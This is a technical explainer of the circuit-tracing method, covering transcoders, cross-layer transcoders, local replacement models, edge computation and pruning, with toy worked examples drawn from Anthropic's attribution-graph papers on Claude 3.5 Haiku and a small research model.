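# Attribution graphs in Claude 3.5 Haiku and the open circuit-tracing tools

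## What were the researchers trying to see inside the model?

An attribution graph is a diagram of the steps a language model takes to get from a particular prompt to its next word. Researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, presented the method in two companion papers on 27 March 2025. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, described the method and measured how well it works, mostly on a small 18-layer research model called 18L. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, applied it to Claude 3.5 Haiku, which was released in October 2024 and was still Anthropic's lightweight production model when the papers came out. They report that the method gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

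18L was only pretrained, which taught it to continue text. Haiku was also finetuned to be an assistant, and Ameisen and colleagues found that the concepts inside it were often richer.

Both papers came out as web pages with interactive diagrams rather than as PDFs, on a site called the Transformer Circuits Thread. The software developer Willison (2025) welcomed this choice the same day in *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. The web pages are still the versions to cite, and *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (August 2026) cites both papers at their original addresses.

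The work belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a neural network's internal mechanisms relate to its behaviour. The field exists because, as the survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) puts it, people specify how a model learns but not what it learns. For example, Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model may have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then that the capital of Texas is Austin, or it may have met a similar sentence in training and memorised the ending. Trying many related prompts would give hints, but both routes lead to the same answer here, so researchers have to look at what happens between the prompt and the answer to find out which one the model took.

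### From the prompt to the next word

A language model first splits its text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or special characters from a fixed vocabulary. The Dallas prompt has about ten tokens. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) defines the model as a function that takes a sequence of tokens and returns, at each position, one number for every token in the vocabulary. A standard formula turns these numbers, called logits, into probabilities, which are used to choose the next token. At the last token of the Dallas prompt, "is", the highest logit is for "Austin".

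In between, every position has a running vector, a long list of numbers that starts out as little more than the identity of the token and its place in the prompt. Each layer of the model adds to this vector twice. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, give the equations. Somewhat simplified, with x for the vector at one position as it enters a layer, they are:

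y = x + attention(x and the vectors at earlier positions)

new x = y + MLP(y)

Each layer adds to the vector without overwriting what earlier layers contributed. Researchers call this running sum the residual stream, and they say that each part of the model "reads from" it and "writes to" it. Because the vector is a sum, they can separate it into what each earlier part supplied, and circuit tracing depends on this.

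The MLP (multi-layer perceptron) layers process each position separately. An MLP layer multiplies the incoming vector by a table of learned weights, passes each resulting number through a simple nonlinear function, and multiplies again to get its output. The units in the middle are the neurons. At the position of "Dallas", an MLP layer could add something that stands for Texas, but it could not by itself use the word "capital" a few tokens earlier.

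Moving information between positions is the job of attention. The stream at "is" starts with nothing in it about Dallas or about capitals, and only attention can bring that in. An attention layer consists of several heads, and each head has two parts, which Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, describe as independent operators:

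- The QK circuit (for "query" and "key") compares the vector at "is" with the vector at each position up to that point and computes a score for each pair. After normalisation these scores are the attention pattern, the weights that say how much "is" draws on "Dallas", on "capital" and so on.
- The OV circuit (for "output" and "value") determines what the head copies. It applies the same linear transformation to the vector at every position and adds the results to the stream at "is", in the proportions that the attention pattern gives.

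Once the attention pattern is fixed, the rest of what a head does is linear. If the "Texas" component at the earlier position doubles, twice as much of it arrives at "is". Anthropic's graphs rely on this linearity and take the attention patterns as given. They can show information about Texas arriving at the last position, but not why the head attended to the position that information came from.

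### Why single neurons are hard to read

Earlier researchers found circuits in vision models made of neurons that appear to stand for visual concepts. Neurons in language models are harder to interpret because they are often polysemantic, meaning that one neuron responds to many unrelated things. A researcher therefore learns very little from seeing only that a neuron is active on "Dallas".

Superposition is a leading explanation for polysemanticity, in which one neuron responds to many concepts. A model has to represent far more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons, and each neuron takes part in many concepts. This can work because few concepts are relevant to any one stretch of text, so the overlaps do little harm. Ameisen and colleagues call superposition one reason for polysemanticity, perhaps not the only one, and consider the mismatch between neurons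 and concepts a major obstacle to the whole programme. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) disputes that neurons are such a poor starting point.

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are an attempt to undo the spreading. An SAE is a separate, much smaller network that researchers train on vectors taken from inside the model. It expands a vector x into a far longer list of numbers f and then rebuilds x from that list:

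f = ReLU(Ex + b)

x̂ = Df

Here E and D are tables of learned weights, b is a learned offset, and ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Training minimises ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f‖₁, where the first term penalises differences between x and its copy x̂, and the second penalises activity in f, so that only a few of its many entries are above zero for any given input. The constant λ sets the trade-off between the two. Each entry of f is a feature. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They name a feature after training, chiefly by reading the passages on which it is most active. These passages often have something recognisable in common, such as a mention of Texas.

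By mid-2024, according to Barez and colleagues, SAEs were extracting features from models with billions of parameters. Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues name Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 among these models in a joint overview by Anthropic, Google DeepMind and three other organisations, published on the website Neuronpedia. Features tend to respond to fewer unrelated things than neurons do, but they can still mix concepts. When Ameisen and colleagues traced a prompt about the basketball player Michael Jordan, their group of "Michael Jordan" features included one that responds more strongly to the word "synergy" than to Jordan.

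### From features to circuits

Suppose a researcher runs the Dallas prompt and finds a "Texas" feature active. This suggests that the model used Texas to reach Austin, but it might represent Texas and still get to Austin by the memorised route. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (2026), a philosophy paper, makes the same point about a medical prompt in which Haiku must suggest one more symptom to ask a pregnant patient about. To know how the model arrived at its suggestion, a researcher needs to see the connections between features as well as the features themselves.

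Features and their connections make up a circuit, though the word has no settled definition. In the original sense, which Ameisen and colleagues trace to the "Circuits" research programme of 2020, a circuit is a subgraph of the network whose nodes are directions in the space of activations and whose edges are the weights between them. Many researchers now use the word for any subgraph of components, and compute the edges using some measure of influence. Some also require that the subgraph be sufficient to produce the behaviour, as *Mechanism Shift During Post-training from Autoregressive to Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does. Anthropic's papers use the word for the way features interact to produce an output, and do not require their simplified diagrams to be sufficient. These diagrams often leave out parts that are necessary but "boring", such as features that only indicate that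 the prompt is a maths problem, and Ameisen and colleagues chose not to measure whether the remaining parts would be sufficient.

SAEs are awkward tools for finding circuits because of the MLP layers. Suppose one SAE finds a "Dallas" feature in the input to an MLP layer and another finds a "Texas" feature in its output. Each feature is typically a blend of a great many neurons, so the effect of one on the other passes through all those neurons, each with its own nonlinearity, and depends on whatever else is in the residual stream at the time. A researcher can measure the effect on one prompt, for instance by changing the first feature and watching the second, but can't be certain that the result holds for other prompts. Dunefsky and colleagues give the example of an input feature for Polish surnames that turns out to matter for some output feature. A measurement on one input can't show whether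 English surnames would have had the same effect, or whether the Polish feature is active in some texts where the output feature is not.

A transcoder gets around this with a change to the training target. It has the same form as an SAE, a wide layer in which few features are active, but it takes in the *input* of an MLP layer and learns to predict that layer's *output*. With TC(x) for the prediction and z for the feature activations, training minimises

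‖MLP(x) − TC(x)‖² + λ‖z‖₁

An SAE describes a representation: it breaks down what is in a vector at one point in the model. A transcoder describes a computation, since its features stand in for the step that the MLP performs. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines what in the stream switches it on, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the stream when it is on. At a single token position, the direct contribution of an earlier feature to a feature in a later layer is then

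(activation of the earlier feature) × (decoder vector of the earlier · encoder vector of the later)

where the dot stands for the ordinary dot product of two vectors. Only the first factor depends on the prompt. The second comes straight from the trained weights and is the same for every text the model will ever process. Dunefsky and colleagues used this kind of arithmetic to compare one feature in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model, with every token in the model's vocabulary. The best matches were "oglu", "owsky", "zyk", "chenko" and "kowski", which suggests a feature for surnames, mostly Polish ones, before anyone has looked at a single sentence.

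Transcoders still contain a nonlinear function, but Ge and colleagues argue that they improve on the original MLP because the function acts on units that a person can interpret. In the MLP, an influence has to pass through neurons with no clear meaning of their own, whereas the nonlinearity inside each transcoder feature only determines whether, and how strongly, that feature is on. If an earlier feature was the main cause of a later one on one prompt, it will probably switch the later one on again on other prompts, unless another feature counteracts it.

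Transcoders would be of little use if their features were harder to understand than those of SAEs, so Dunefsky and colleagues compared the two on Pythia-410M, an open model with 410 million parameters. They took 50 random features from a transcoder and 50 from an SAE at the same layer, shuffled them, and judged each one without knowing its origin. They found 41 of the transcoder features and 38 of the SAE features interpretable. One transcoder feature and four SAE features made no sense to them, and they were unsure about the other eight in each group. Because the samples were small and the researchers did the judging themselves, the result suggests only that transcoders are about as interpretable as SAEs. A transcoder may also misrepresent how the MLP works, because it is trained to match the MLP's output and nothing guarantees that it computes that output in the same way.

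### What was new in 2025

Dunefsky and colleagues drew graphs of this kind before Anthropic did. They started from a chosen feature on a given prompt, found the earlier features that contributed most to it, and repeated the step backwards until they had a subgraph. They trained transcoders on models of up to 1.4 billion parameters, but the circuit they analysed in depth was in GPT-2 small. Ge and colleagues combined transcoders for the MLP layers with SAEs elsewhere in GPT-2 small and held the attention patterns fixed, which gave them a graph with only linear connections for each prompt. In one case, they studied how the model completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave the bag to" with "Mary". Ameisen and colleagues say their own graphs use essentially the same core logic as those of Dunefsky and colleagues, with four differences. First, their features are cross-layer, so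 one feature can contribute to the MLP outputs of many layers and replace a string of near-duplicates. Second, they keep error nodes for whatever the transcoder failed to reconstruct, while Ge and colleagues removed such nodes because nobody can interpret them. Third, they prune more globally, ranking nodes by their influence on the final output along all paths, while Dunefsky and colleagues kept the strongest contributors at each step back. Fourth, they built a much richer interface for exploring the graphs. Arguably, the larger difference is that nobody had drawn such graphs for a commercial model of Haiku's class.

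For the Dallas prompt, the graph contained both routes to "Austin" that one might have guessed. In one, "Dallas" features promote "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The other goes more directly from "Dallas" to "Austin". Lindsey and colleagues conclude that the model reasons in two steps here and also uses a shortcut.

This finding is about one prompt. The Neuronpedia overview by Lindsey and colleagues compares attribution graphs to "execution traces", which are records of a single run of a program. The graphs can show how a model got from Dallas to Austin, but they don't directly show how it stores facts about cities and states in general. Ameisen and colleagues would like a general description of the model, with units and connections that keep their meaning on every input. They call this the "North Star" of circuit research and say that their own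 graphs, which are valid only locally, fall short of it.

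## How does a cross-layer transcoder stand in for part of the model?

Attention becomes linear once its pattern is fixed, so the MLP layers are the main obstacle to a graph with linear connections. Ameisen and colleagues trained a single substitute for all of a model's MLP layers, called a cross-layer transcoder (CLT). Each feature reads from the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one. An ordinary transcoder, called a per-layer transcoder (PLT) in comparisons with CLTs, writes only to its own layer.

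### The equations

Let x_ℓ be the residual stream at layer ℓ, at one token position. The CLT computes the activations of that layer's features as

a_ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc,ℓ · x_ℓ)

Here a_ℓ is a list with one number per feature. The encoder, W_enc,ℓ, is a table of learned weights with one row per feature. Multiplying it by x_ℓ gives each feature a raw score, called its preactivation. JumpReLU leaves a score unchanged if it is above that feature's threshold, which is learned during training, and sets it to zero otherwise. Plain ReLU is the same function with every threshold at zero.

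Let y_ℓ be the output of the original model's MLP at layer ℓ. The CLT's reconstruction of it, ŷ_ℓ, is a sum over the features of that layer and all earlier ones:

ŷ_ℓ = W_dec,1→ℓ · a₁ + W_dec,2→ℓ · a₂ + … + W_dec,ℓ→ℓ · a_ℓ

Each decoder W_dec,k→ℓ has one column for each feature of layer k. The column is the vector that the feature adds to the MLP output at layer ℓ per unit of activation. The research model 18L has no MLP in the first of its 18 layers, so its CLT has 17 layers. A feature in the first CLT layer has 17 decoder vectors, and a feature in the last has one.

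Training minimises the sum of two losses, for all layers together:

reconstruction loss = Σ_ℓ ‖ŷ_ℓ − y_ℓ‖²

sparsity loss = λ Σ_ℓ Σ_i tanh(c · ‖w_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i)

The reconstruction loss is the squared error of an ordinary transcoder, summed over the layers. The sparsity loss is summed over every feature i of every layer ℓ. Here a_ℓ,i is the feature's activation and w_ℓ,i is all its decoder vectors joined into one, so ‖w_ℓ,i‖ · a_ℓ,i measures how much the feature outputs in total. The tanh function rises from 0 and levels off at 1, and the constant c sets how soon it levels off. A clearly active feature therefore adds about 1 to the sum however strong its activation, so the sum is close to a count of the active features. As in an SAE, λ sets the trade-off with accuracy. Ameisen and colleagues found that JumpReLU with a tanh penalty did modestly better than the alternatives they tried, and they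 suspect that other choices could do about as well.

### A case with two layers and three features

As an example, suppose a model has two layers, one token position, no attention and no normalisation, and its residual stream holds two numbers. At the end, the first number is the logit for "Austin" and the second is the logit for "Houston". The CLT has features A and B in layer 1 and feature C in layer 2.

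The stream enters layer 1 as x₁ = (2, 1). Feature A has the encoder vector (1, 0) and a threshold of 0.5. Its preactivation is 1×2 + 0×1 = 2, which is above the threshold, so A is active with a value of 2. Feature B has the encoder vector (0, 1) and a threshold of 1.5. Its preactivation is 1, which is below the threshold, so B is inactive, although a plain ReLU would have given it a value of 1.

For each unit of activation, A writes (0, 1) to the MLP output of layer 1 and (0, 0.5) to the MLP output of layer 2. The reconstruction at layer 1 is therefore ŷ₁ = 2 × (0, 1) = (0, 2). Suppose the real MLP's output is y₁ = (0, 3). The reconstruction then falls short by (0, 1).

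During training the CLT reads the original model's stream, which enters layer 2 as x₂ = (2, 1) + (0, 3) = (2, 4). Feature C has the encoder vector (0, 1) and a threshold of 3.5. Its preactivation is 4, so it is on at 4, and it writes (1, 0) per unit. Both A and C contribute to the second reconstruction:

ŷ₂ = 2 × (0, 0.5) + 4 × (1, 0) = (4, 1)

If the real output is y₂ = (5, 1), the original model ends with (2, 4) + (5, 1) = (7, 5) and predicts "Austin". Each of the two reconstructions is off by 1 in one coordinate, so the reconstruction loss is 1 + 1 = 2. The sparsity loss is calculated here with c = 1. A's concatenated decoder vectors are (0, 1, 0, 0.5), which has a length of about 1.12, so A contributes tanh(1.12 × 2), or about 0.98. C contributes tanh(1 × 4), which is just under 1, and B contributes 0. The total is about 1.98λ for two active features.

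### Sizes and errors

Ameisen and colleagues trained CLTs with 300,000 to 10 million total features for 18L and 300,000 to 30 million for Claude 3.5 Haiku. They used only pretraining text for 18L and added finetuning data for Haiku. Lindsey and colleagues used the 30-million-feature CLT for their case studies.

The largest CLT for 18L had a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%, averaged over layers, with 88 features active per token on average. The largest Haiku CLT had an error of 21.7%, with 235 active features. In both, fewer than one feature in 100,000 is active on a given token. The Haiku CLT, which was used for the better-known findings, has three times as many features as the 18L CLT and more of them active at once, but it still leaves nearly twice as large a share of the MLP outputs unexplained.

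The number of active features is partly a choice, and Ameisen and colleagues aimed for the low hundreds because early trials suggested that this gave interpretable graphs. With a constant λ, larger Haiku CLTs would have used more features per token, so the researchers raised λ with size. Error and the number of active features then both fell as the CLTs grew. For 18L, they kept λ constant, and error fell as CLT size increased while the number of active features stayed roughly level. Larger CLTs also scored better on two interpretability measures judged by a language model.

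Errors of this size are usual for CLTs. *CLT-Forge* (Draye, Palit et al., 2026) reports that CLTs trained with its open-source library explain about 70 to 80% of the variance in the MLP outputs of GPT-2 and Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta. *Cross-Layer TopK* (Zhuo, Zhang et al., 2026) describes CLTs trained on Qwen3-8B-Base, an open model from Alibaba with 36 layers. It measures error as the squared error divided by the variance of the true output, so a CLT that always predicted the average output would score 100%. With JumpReLU, the error was 32.2% with 452 active features per token, and 41% of the features were dead, meaning they had not been active in roughly the last 8 million training tokens. Keeping only the 360 strongest features per token across all layers lowered the error to 27.1% and the share of dead features to 3%. These CLTs had about 1.2 million features in total, far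 fewer than Anthropic's largest, so the figures don't show that Qwen is harder to copy than Haiku.

Zhuo and colleagues also measured the error in each layer, because an average hides the differences between layers. When they gave every layer the same ten active features, the error was 5 to 12% in the first few layers, over 40% in layers 15 to 19, and under 4% in the last. If Haiku is similar, its 21.7% error combines good copies of the first and last layers with considerably worse copies of the middle ones. Ameisen and colleagues find the more abstract features mostly in the middle layers, while early features tend to respond to particular words and late ones tend to promote particular words. The copies may therefore be worst in the layers that interest researchers most.

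### Letting the replacement model run

The reconstruction error is measured with each layer receiving the original model's activations. Ameisen and colleagues also tried a harder test, in which they replaced the MLPs with the CLT's reconstructions and ran the resulting model, called the replacement model, from the prompt to the next token. Its attention layers work as usual and compute their patterns from whatever residual stream reaches them.

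A small error in one layer can switch off a feature in the next and change the replacement model's answer. In the toy case, the stream that enters layer 2 is now (2, 1) + (0, 2) = (2, 3), because the copy at layer 1 was too small. Feature C's preactivation drops from 4 to 3, which is below its threshold, so C stays off. Only A writes to layer 2, so ŷ₂ is (0, 1) and the final stream is (2, 4). This changes the prediction to "Houston". A real CLT also has to read streams unlike those it was trained on, because its training inputs came from the original model.

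With the largest CLT for 18L, the replacement model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50% of the test prompts. Ameisen and colleagues drew these prompts at random from the Pile, an open collection of varied texts. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts where 18L predicted the next token correctly but with less than 80% confidence. The match rate would probably be higher on unfiltered text, which has many easy tokens. It rose with the number of features, and was higher for CLTs than for PLTs with the same total number of features. Zhuo and colleagues based their prompt selection for a different measurement on Anthropic's, but also required that the next token be rare and not appear earlier in the prompt.

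The 50% figure is for 18L and shouldn't be applied to Haiku. Barez and colleagues give it when describing the method but don't name the model. The Haiku CLT's larger reconstruction error suggests Haiku's rate might be lower, but the two models differ in too many ways to infer a number.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) calls the two conditions "clean-input", where each layer's encoder receives the original stream, and "error-propagating", where it receives the altered one. A substitute that exactly replicated each MLP's computation would give similar results under both, so a gap between the results indicates how far the substitute is from replicating that computation.

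Replacement models with lower reconstruction error don't always match the original model's predictions better. Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026), in *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, kept only the most active neurons in each MLP of Gemma 3 4B, an open Google model, and trained a linear correction for each layer's output. The resulting model matched the original's next-token probabilities more closely than a model built from transcoders did, although its reconstruction error was much higher. They conclude that some of what transcoders capture doesn't affect the model's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because they trained the correction partly on next-token probabilities, whereas transcoders are usually trained to match the MLP output. CLTs could also be trained on a target closer to their eventual use, but when Draye and colleagues tried to optimise a score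 for the resulting graphs directly, training became unstable and noisy.

### Fitting the replacement to one prompt

If the replacement model answers "Houston" where the original answers "Austin", its inner workings can't explain the original's answer. Ameisen and colleagues therefore don't draw their graphs from the freely running model. For every prompt they study, they build a corrected version, the local replacement model:

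1. They run the original model on the prompt and record the attention patterns, the MLP outputs and the normalisation denominators. (A transformer rescales the stream before each attention or MLP layer by dividing it by a measure of its size, and this divisor is the denominator.)
2. They compute the CLT's features from the recorded stream, and from these the reconstruction of every MLP output.
3. They subtract each reconstruction from the true output. The difference is the error at that layer and token position.
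4. They assemble a model in which the CLT replaces the MLPs, the recorded attention patterns and denominators are constants, and each error is a constant added to the reconstruction at its place.

On the prompt it was made for, this model reproduces every activation and logit of the original exactly. Both models start from the same token vectors. At the first layer, the same attention pattern acts on the same stream, so the CLT receives the same input as in step 2. The same features activate and give the same reconstruction, and adding the recorded error restores the true MLP output. The stream entering the next layer is therefore identical too, and the same reasoning applies to each later layer.

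In the toy case, the errors are (0, 3) − (0, 2) = (0, 1) at layer 1 and (5, 1) − (4, 1) = (1, 0) at layer 2. The table compares the runs.

| Run | Stream entering layer 2 | Feature C | Final stream | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | (2, 4) | none | (7, 5) | Austin |
| Replacement model, running freely | (2, 3) | off | (2, 4) | Houston |
| Local replacement model | (2, 4) | on at 4 | (7, 5) | Austin |
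| Local replacement model from a CLT whose features never come on | (2, 4) | off | (7, 5) | Austin |

The last row shows why the exact match is no evidence about mechanism. If no feature is ever active, every reconstruction is zero and the errors are the whole MLP outputs, (0, 3) and (5, 1). The model still matches exactly, even though it explains nothing. Any CLT would match, whether well trained, badly trained or filled with random numbers, because the procedure adds back whatever the reconstruction misses.

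With a good CLT, the errors are smaller and more of the answer passes through features. But the local replacement model holds the errors constant. If a researcher switches off feature A, it still adds (0, 1) and (1, 0), the errors from the original prompt, while the original MLPs would recompute their outputs. Ameisen and colleagues compare this to a Taylor approximation, which matches a function at one point and becomes less accurate further away. They need perturbation experiments on the original model to find out how quickly the local replacement model diverges from it.

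With attention and normalisation held constant, the only nonlinear steps left are the features' thresholds, and the local replacement model amounts to one very large network of features that spans all the tokens of the prompt. This network is much simpler than the original model, but its connections are facts about the replacement. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that a transcoder's weights describe the original model only as far as the approximation is good, and that no bound on the approximation error carries over into the attributions. The method therefore gives the strength of a connection between two features without a margin of error.

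A transcoder can reproduce a layer's outputs very accurately and still compute them differently. *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness* (Olah, 2025) gives an example small enough to check completely. The original layer computes the absolute value of each input with two neurons, one for positive values and one for negative. A transcoder trained on random inputs finds almost exactly these neurons. Olah then made one input, with a 1 in the first three places and 0 everywhere else, account for 5% of the training data. The transcoder learned an extra feature that responds to this input as a whole and produces the whole output, although no part of the original layer is specific to it. The sparsity penalty encourages this because it is lower for one active feature than for three.

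Olah describes the note as very preliminary. As a remedy, he tried penalising differences in how the two layers' outputs respond to small changes in their inputs. This removed the extra feature in the toy case, though he doesn't think a transcoder should match a real model perfectly in this respect, since superposition blurs the responses. He also argues that there is a limit to how far transcoders can depart from the model's computation, because they have to reproduce the true result after every layer with only one nonlinear step. Similarly, a sorting program that had to match another's memory after each operation would probably be using the same algorithm.

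This protection seems weaker for a CLT, which has to match the output of every MLP but doesn't have to compute that output from the residual stream at the same layer. A feature that reads from the stream at layer 1 can directly supply part of the MLP output at layer 17, no matter how many steps the original model took in between.

### What writing across layers buys, and what it risks

Ameisen and colleagues accept this risk because PLT graphs are full of repetition. They gave 18L the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", whose correct completion is "Denmark". With PLTs, the graph contained a path of length seven consisting only of Copenhagen features, each activating the next. A CLT collapsed this chain into features at layer 1 that write directly to the later layers.

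Such chains may arise because the size of the residual stream grows exponentially from layer to layer in 18L, as it does in several families of open models. Normalisation divides by that size, so a contribution from an early layer fades unless later layers add to it again. A PLT needs a separate Copenhagen feature for each of these additions, while a CLT can represent them all as one feature with many decoder vectors.

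Ameisen and colleagues compare two graphs of the same prompt, a capital-city analogy, one made with a CLT and one with PLTs, each with 10 million features. The average path from an input token to the output has a length of 2.3 in the CLT graph and 3.7 in the PLT graph. A shorter path has fewer links to interpret and fewer points where a missing feature can interrupt it. For example, if the PLT for one layer lacks a Copenhagen feature, a researcher tracing the path backwards can't follow it past that layer.

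But the Copenhagen chain in the PLT graph was only partly repetition. Some Copenhagen features activated a Denmark feature, and from then on Copenhagen and Denmark features reinforced each other from layer to layer. The CLT graph shows none of this. The PLTs are substitutes too, so their graph doesn't prove that 18L works this way. To the extent that 18L does, Ameisen and colleagues consider the CLT unfaithful to the mechanism.

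The sparsity loss may even favour this kind of omission. In the toy case, if A wrote only to layer 1, its term in the loss would be tanh(2), or about 0.96, compared with 0.98 when it also writes to layer 2. The extra decoder vector adds less than 0.02 to the loss, while a new feature in layer 2 doing the same job would add close to 1. The loss is often lowest when a feature detects something early and writes its consequences to every later layer.

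Zhuo and colleagues' results on Qwen fit this. When they let training distribute the 360 active features freely over the 36 layers, an average of ten per layer, layer 3 got 13.8 even though it is easy to reconstruct, and the last layer got 0.9. They think this happens because early features can write to all later layers with little downside. We can't tell from the distribution alone whether those features avoid duplication, as intended, or skip real steps.

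*Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* studies a toy model known to compute a Boolean function in several steps. The CLT can match the model's behaviour while replacing those steps with a sum of one-step connections from input to output. The paper's evidence from real language models is preliminary. It consists of cases where CLTs and PLTs imply sharply different circuits for the same behaviour, so at least one of them must be wrong, but these cases don't show which one.

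This bias toward skipping steps makes some findings more open to doubt than others. On the Dallas prompt, a CLT that collapsed steps would tend to lose Texas and connect Dallas directly to Austin, so the bias is unlikely to have produced the two-step route that Lindsey and colleagues found in Haiku. The shortcut they found beside it is more open to doubt, because a CLT that skipped the Texas step would show the same direct connection.

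## How is an attribution graph computed and reduced to a readable size?

The local replacement model reproduces one run of the original model exactly and is linear apart from the features' thresholds. A researcher can therefore split any feature's input into contributions from earlier parts of the run and draw each one as an arrow. Even a short prompt produces far too many arrows to read, so Ameisen and colleagues discard most of them with an algorithm and sort the rest by hand.

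### Nodes and edges

An attribution graph has four types of node:

- Output nodes stand for possible next tokens, such as "Austin". Hanna, Piotrowski and colleagues (2025), in *circuit-tracer*, describe an open-source library for the method, which includes the ten most likely tokens, or fewer if fewer are enough to cover 95% of the probability.
- Feature nodes stand for one active feature at one token position. A "Texas" feature that is active at both "Dallas" and "is" gives two nodes, and an inactive feature gives none.
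- Embedding nodes stand for the tokens of the prompt, as the vectors that enter the first layer.
- Error nodes stand for whatever the CLT failed to reconstruct at one layer and position.

Edges start at feature, embedding or error nodes and end at feature or output nodes. Nothing comes before an embedding, so it has no incoming edges. The local replacement model treats errors as constants, so error nodes have no incoming edges either, and a researcher can't trace a path back past one.

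The weight of the edge from a source s to a target t is

A_s→t = a_s × w_s→t

Here a_s is the source's activation and w_s→t is the linear weight from source to target. If both nodes are features at the same token position, w_s→t is the dot product of the source's decoder vector and the target's encoder vector. For a CLT, this dot product is summed over all the source's decoder vectors that write to layers before the target's.

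The source can also reach the target through attention. A route from one to the other goes up one layer at a time. At each layer the source's vector either stays in the residual stream, which leaves it unchanged, or passes through an attention head, which applies the head's OV transformation and multiplies by the attention weight. Suppose a "Texas" feature is active with a value of 3 at "Dallas" and writes (1, 0) per unit. A head at "is" gives "Dallas" a weight of 0.4, and its OV circuit turns (1, 0) into (0, 2). A feature at "is" with the encoder vector (0, 1) then receives 3 × 0.4 × 2 = 2.4 from "Texas" by this route. The edge weight is the sum over all such routes:

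A_s→t = a_s × Σ_ℓ d_s,ℓ · J_ℓ→t e_t

In this formula, d_s,ℓ is the source's decoder vector for layer ℓ, e_t is the target's encoder vector, and J_ℓ→t is a matrix that adds up every route from the source's position at layer ℓ to the target. The sum runs from the source's layer to the last layer before the target's. For an output node, e_t is instead the vector that the model uses to compute the logit of the node's token.

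None of these routes passes through another feature, so an edge represents only a direct effect. If "Dallas" affects "Austin" through "Texas", the effect appears as a path of several edges.

### Why the edges into a feature add up

A feature's preactivation is the dot product of its encoder vector with the residual stream. With attention and normalisation held constant, the stream is a sum of vectors that each come from one earlier feature, token or error. Each vector's dot product with the encoder vector is the weight of one incoming edge, so the preactivation is exactly the sum of these weights.

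The two-layer toy case from the previous section shows this. The token enters as (2, 1), feature A is on at 2, feature C is on at 4, and the errors are (0, 1) at layer 1 and (1, 0) at layer 2. The edges are:

| Source | Edge to C | Edge to "Austin" | Edge to "Houston" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Feature A | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| Feature C | none | 4 | 0 |
| Error at layer 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Error at layer 2 | none | 1 | 0 |
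| Sum | 4 | 7 | 5 |

The sums match C's preactivation of 4 and the logits of 7 and 5. Feature A's direct edge to "Austin" has a weight of 0, but A supplies half of C's input, and C supplies more than half of the logit for "Austin". Ranking features by direct edges alone would understate A's importance.

The edges sum to the preactivation, which doesn't always show what would happen if a source were missing. The layer 1 error contributes only 1 of C's 4 units, but without it C switches off, as it did when the replacement model ran freely.

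### One backward pass per target

A real model has too many routes to list one by one. Backpropagation, the standard procedure for computing how a network's output depends on its parts, adds them all at once. To find the edges into C, a program starts with C's encoder vector, (0, 1), at the point where C reads the stream, and carries it backwards through the model. The program treats the attention patterns, normalisation denominators and MLP outputs as constants, so the vector passes back only through residual connections and OV circuits.

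The toy case has no attention, so (0, 1) arrives unchanged at layer 1 and at the token. The program then takes the dot product of (0, 1) with the vector each source wrote there. The token gives (2, 1) · (0, 1) = 1, feature A gives (0, 2) · (0, 1) = 2, and the error gives (0, 1) · (0, 1) = 1. One backward pass thus produces the whole column for C, and repeating the pass for every feature and output node produces the whole graph.

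Hanna and colleagues contrast attribution graphs with earlier ways of finding feature circuits. Some researchers switched off each feature in turn and reran the model, which is slow. Others used gradients through the model's nonlinear steps, which is faster but gives only estimates. The edge weights in an attribution graph are exact, but only for the local replacement model.

Computing the graph takes about one backward pass per active feature. At Haiku's average of 235 active features per token, a ten-token prompt has about 2,350 feature nodes and needs about that many passes. To save time, Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start at the output and compute the edges into the most influential nodes first. They treat nodes they haven't yet reached as errors and stop after a set number of nodes. The software package *circuit-tracer* has a default limit of 7,500 feature nodes.

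### The pruning algorithm

Even short prompts can give millions of edges. Most of them matter little to the output, and Ameisen and colleagues remove them in five steps:

1. Replace every edge weight with its absolute value, then divide it by the total for its target, so that the inputs of each node sum to 1. These shares form a matrix A with a row for each target and a column for each source.
2. Add up the paths of every length. The strength of a path is the product of its edges, so A² contains all two-step paths, A³ all three-step paths, and so on. The total is B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I, where I is the identity matrix.
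3. Read off each node's influence on the output from the output node's row of B. If there are several output nodes, average their rows, weighted by the probabilities of the tokens.
4. Rank the nodes by influence and keep the highest, up to about 80% of the total.
5. Normalise the remaining edges again. Score each edge by multiplying its share of the target's input by the target's influence, and keep the highest-scoring edges, up to about 98% of the total.

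The formula in step 2 avoids computing the powers one at a time. The sum is finite because every edge runs forward through the model, so no path can loop.

For example, a graph might have one token, two features (f1 and f2), one error node and one output. f1 gets all its input from the token. f2 gets 0.6 of its input from f1 and 0.4 from the error node. The output gets 0.7 of its input from f2, 0.2 from f1 and 0.1 from the error node.

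| Node | Paths to the output | Influence |
|---|---|---|
| f2 | 0.7 directly | 0.70 |
| f1 | 0.2 directly, plus 0.6 × 0.7 through f2 | 0.62 |
| Token | 1 × 0.62 through f1 | 0.62 |
| Error | 0.1 directly, plus 0.4 × 0.7 through f2 | 0.38 |

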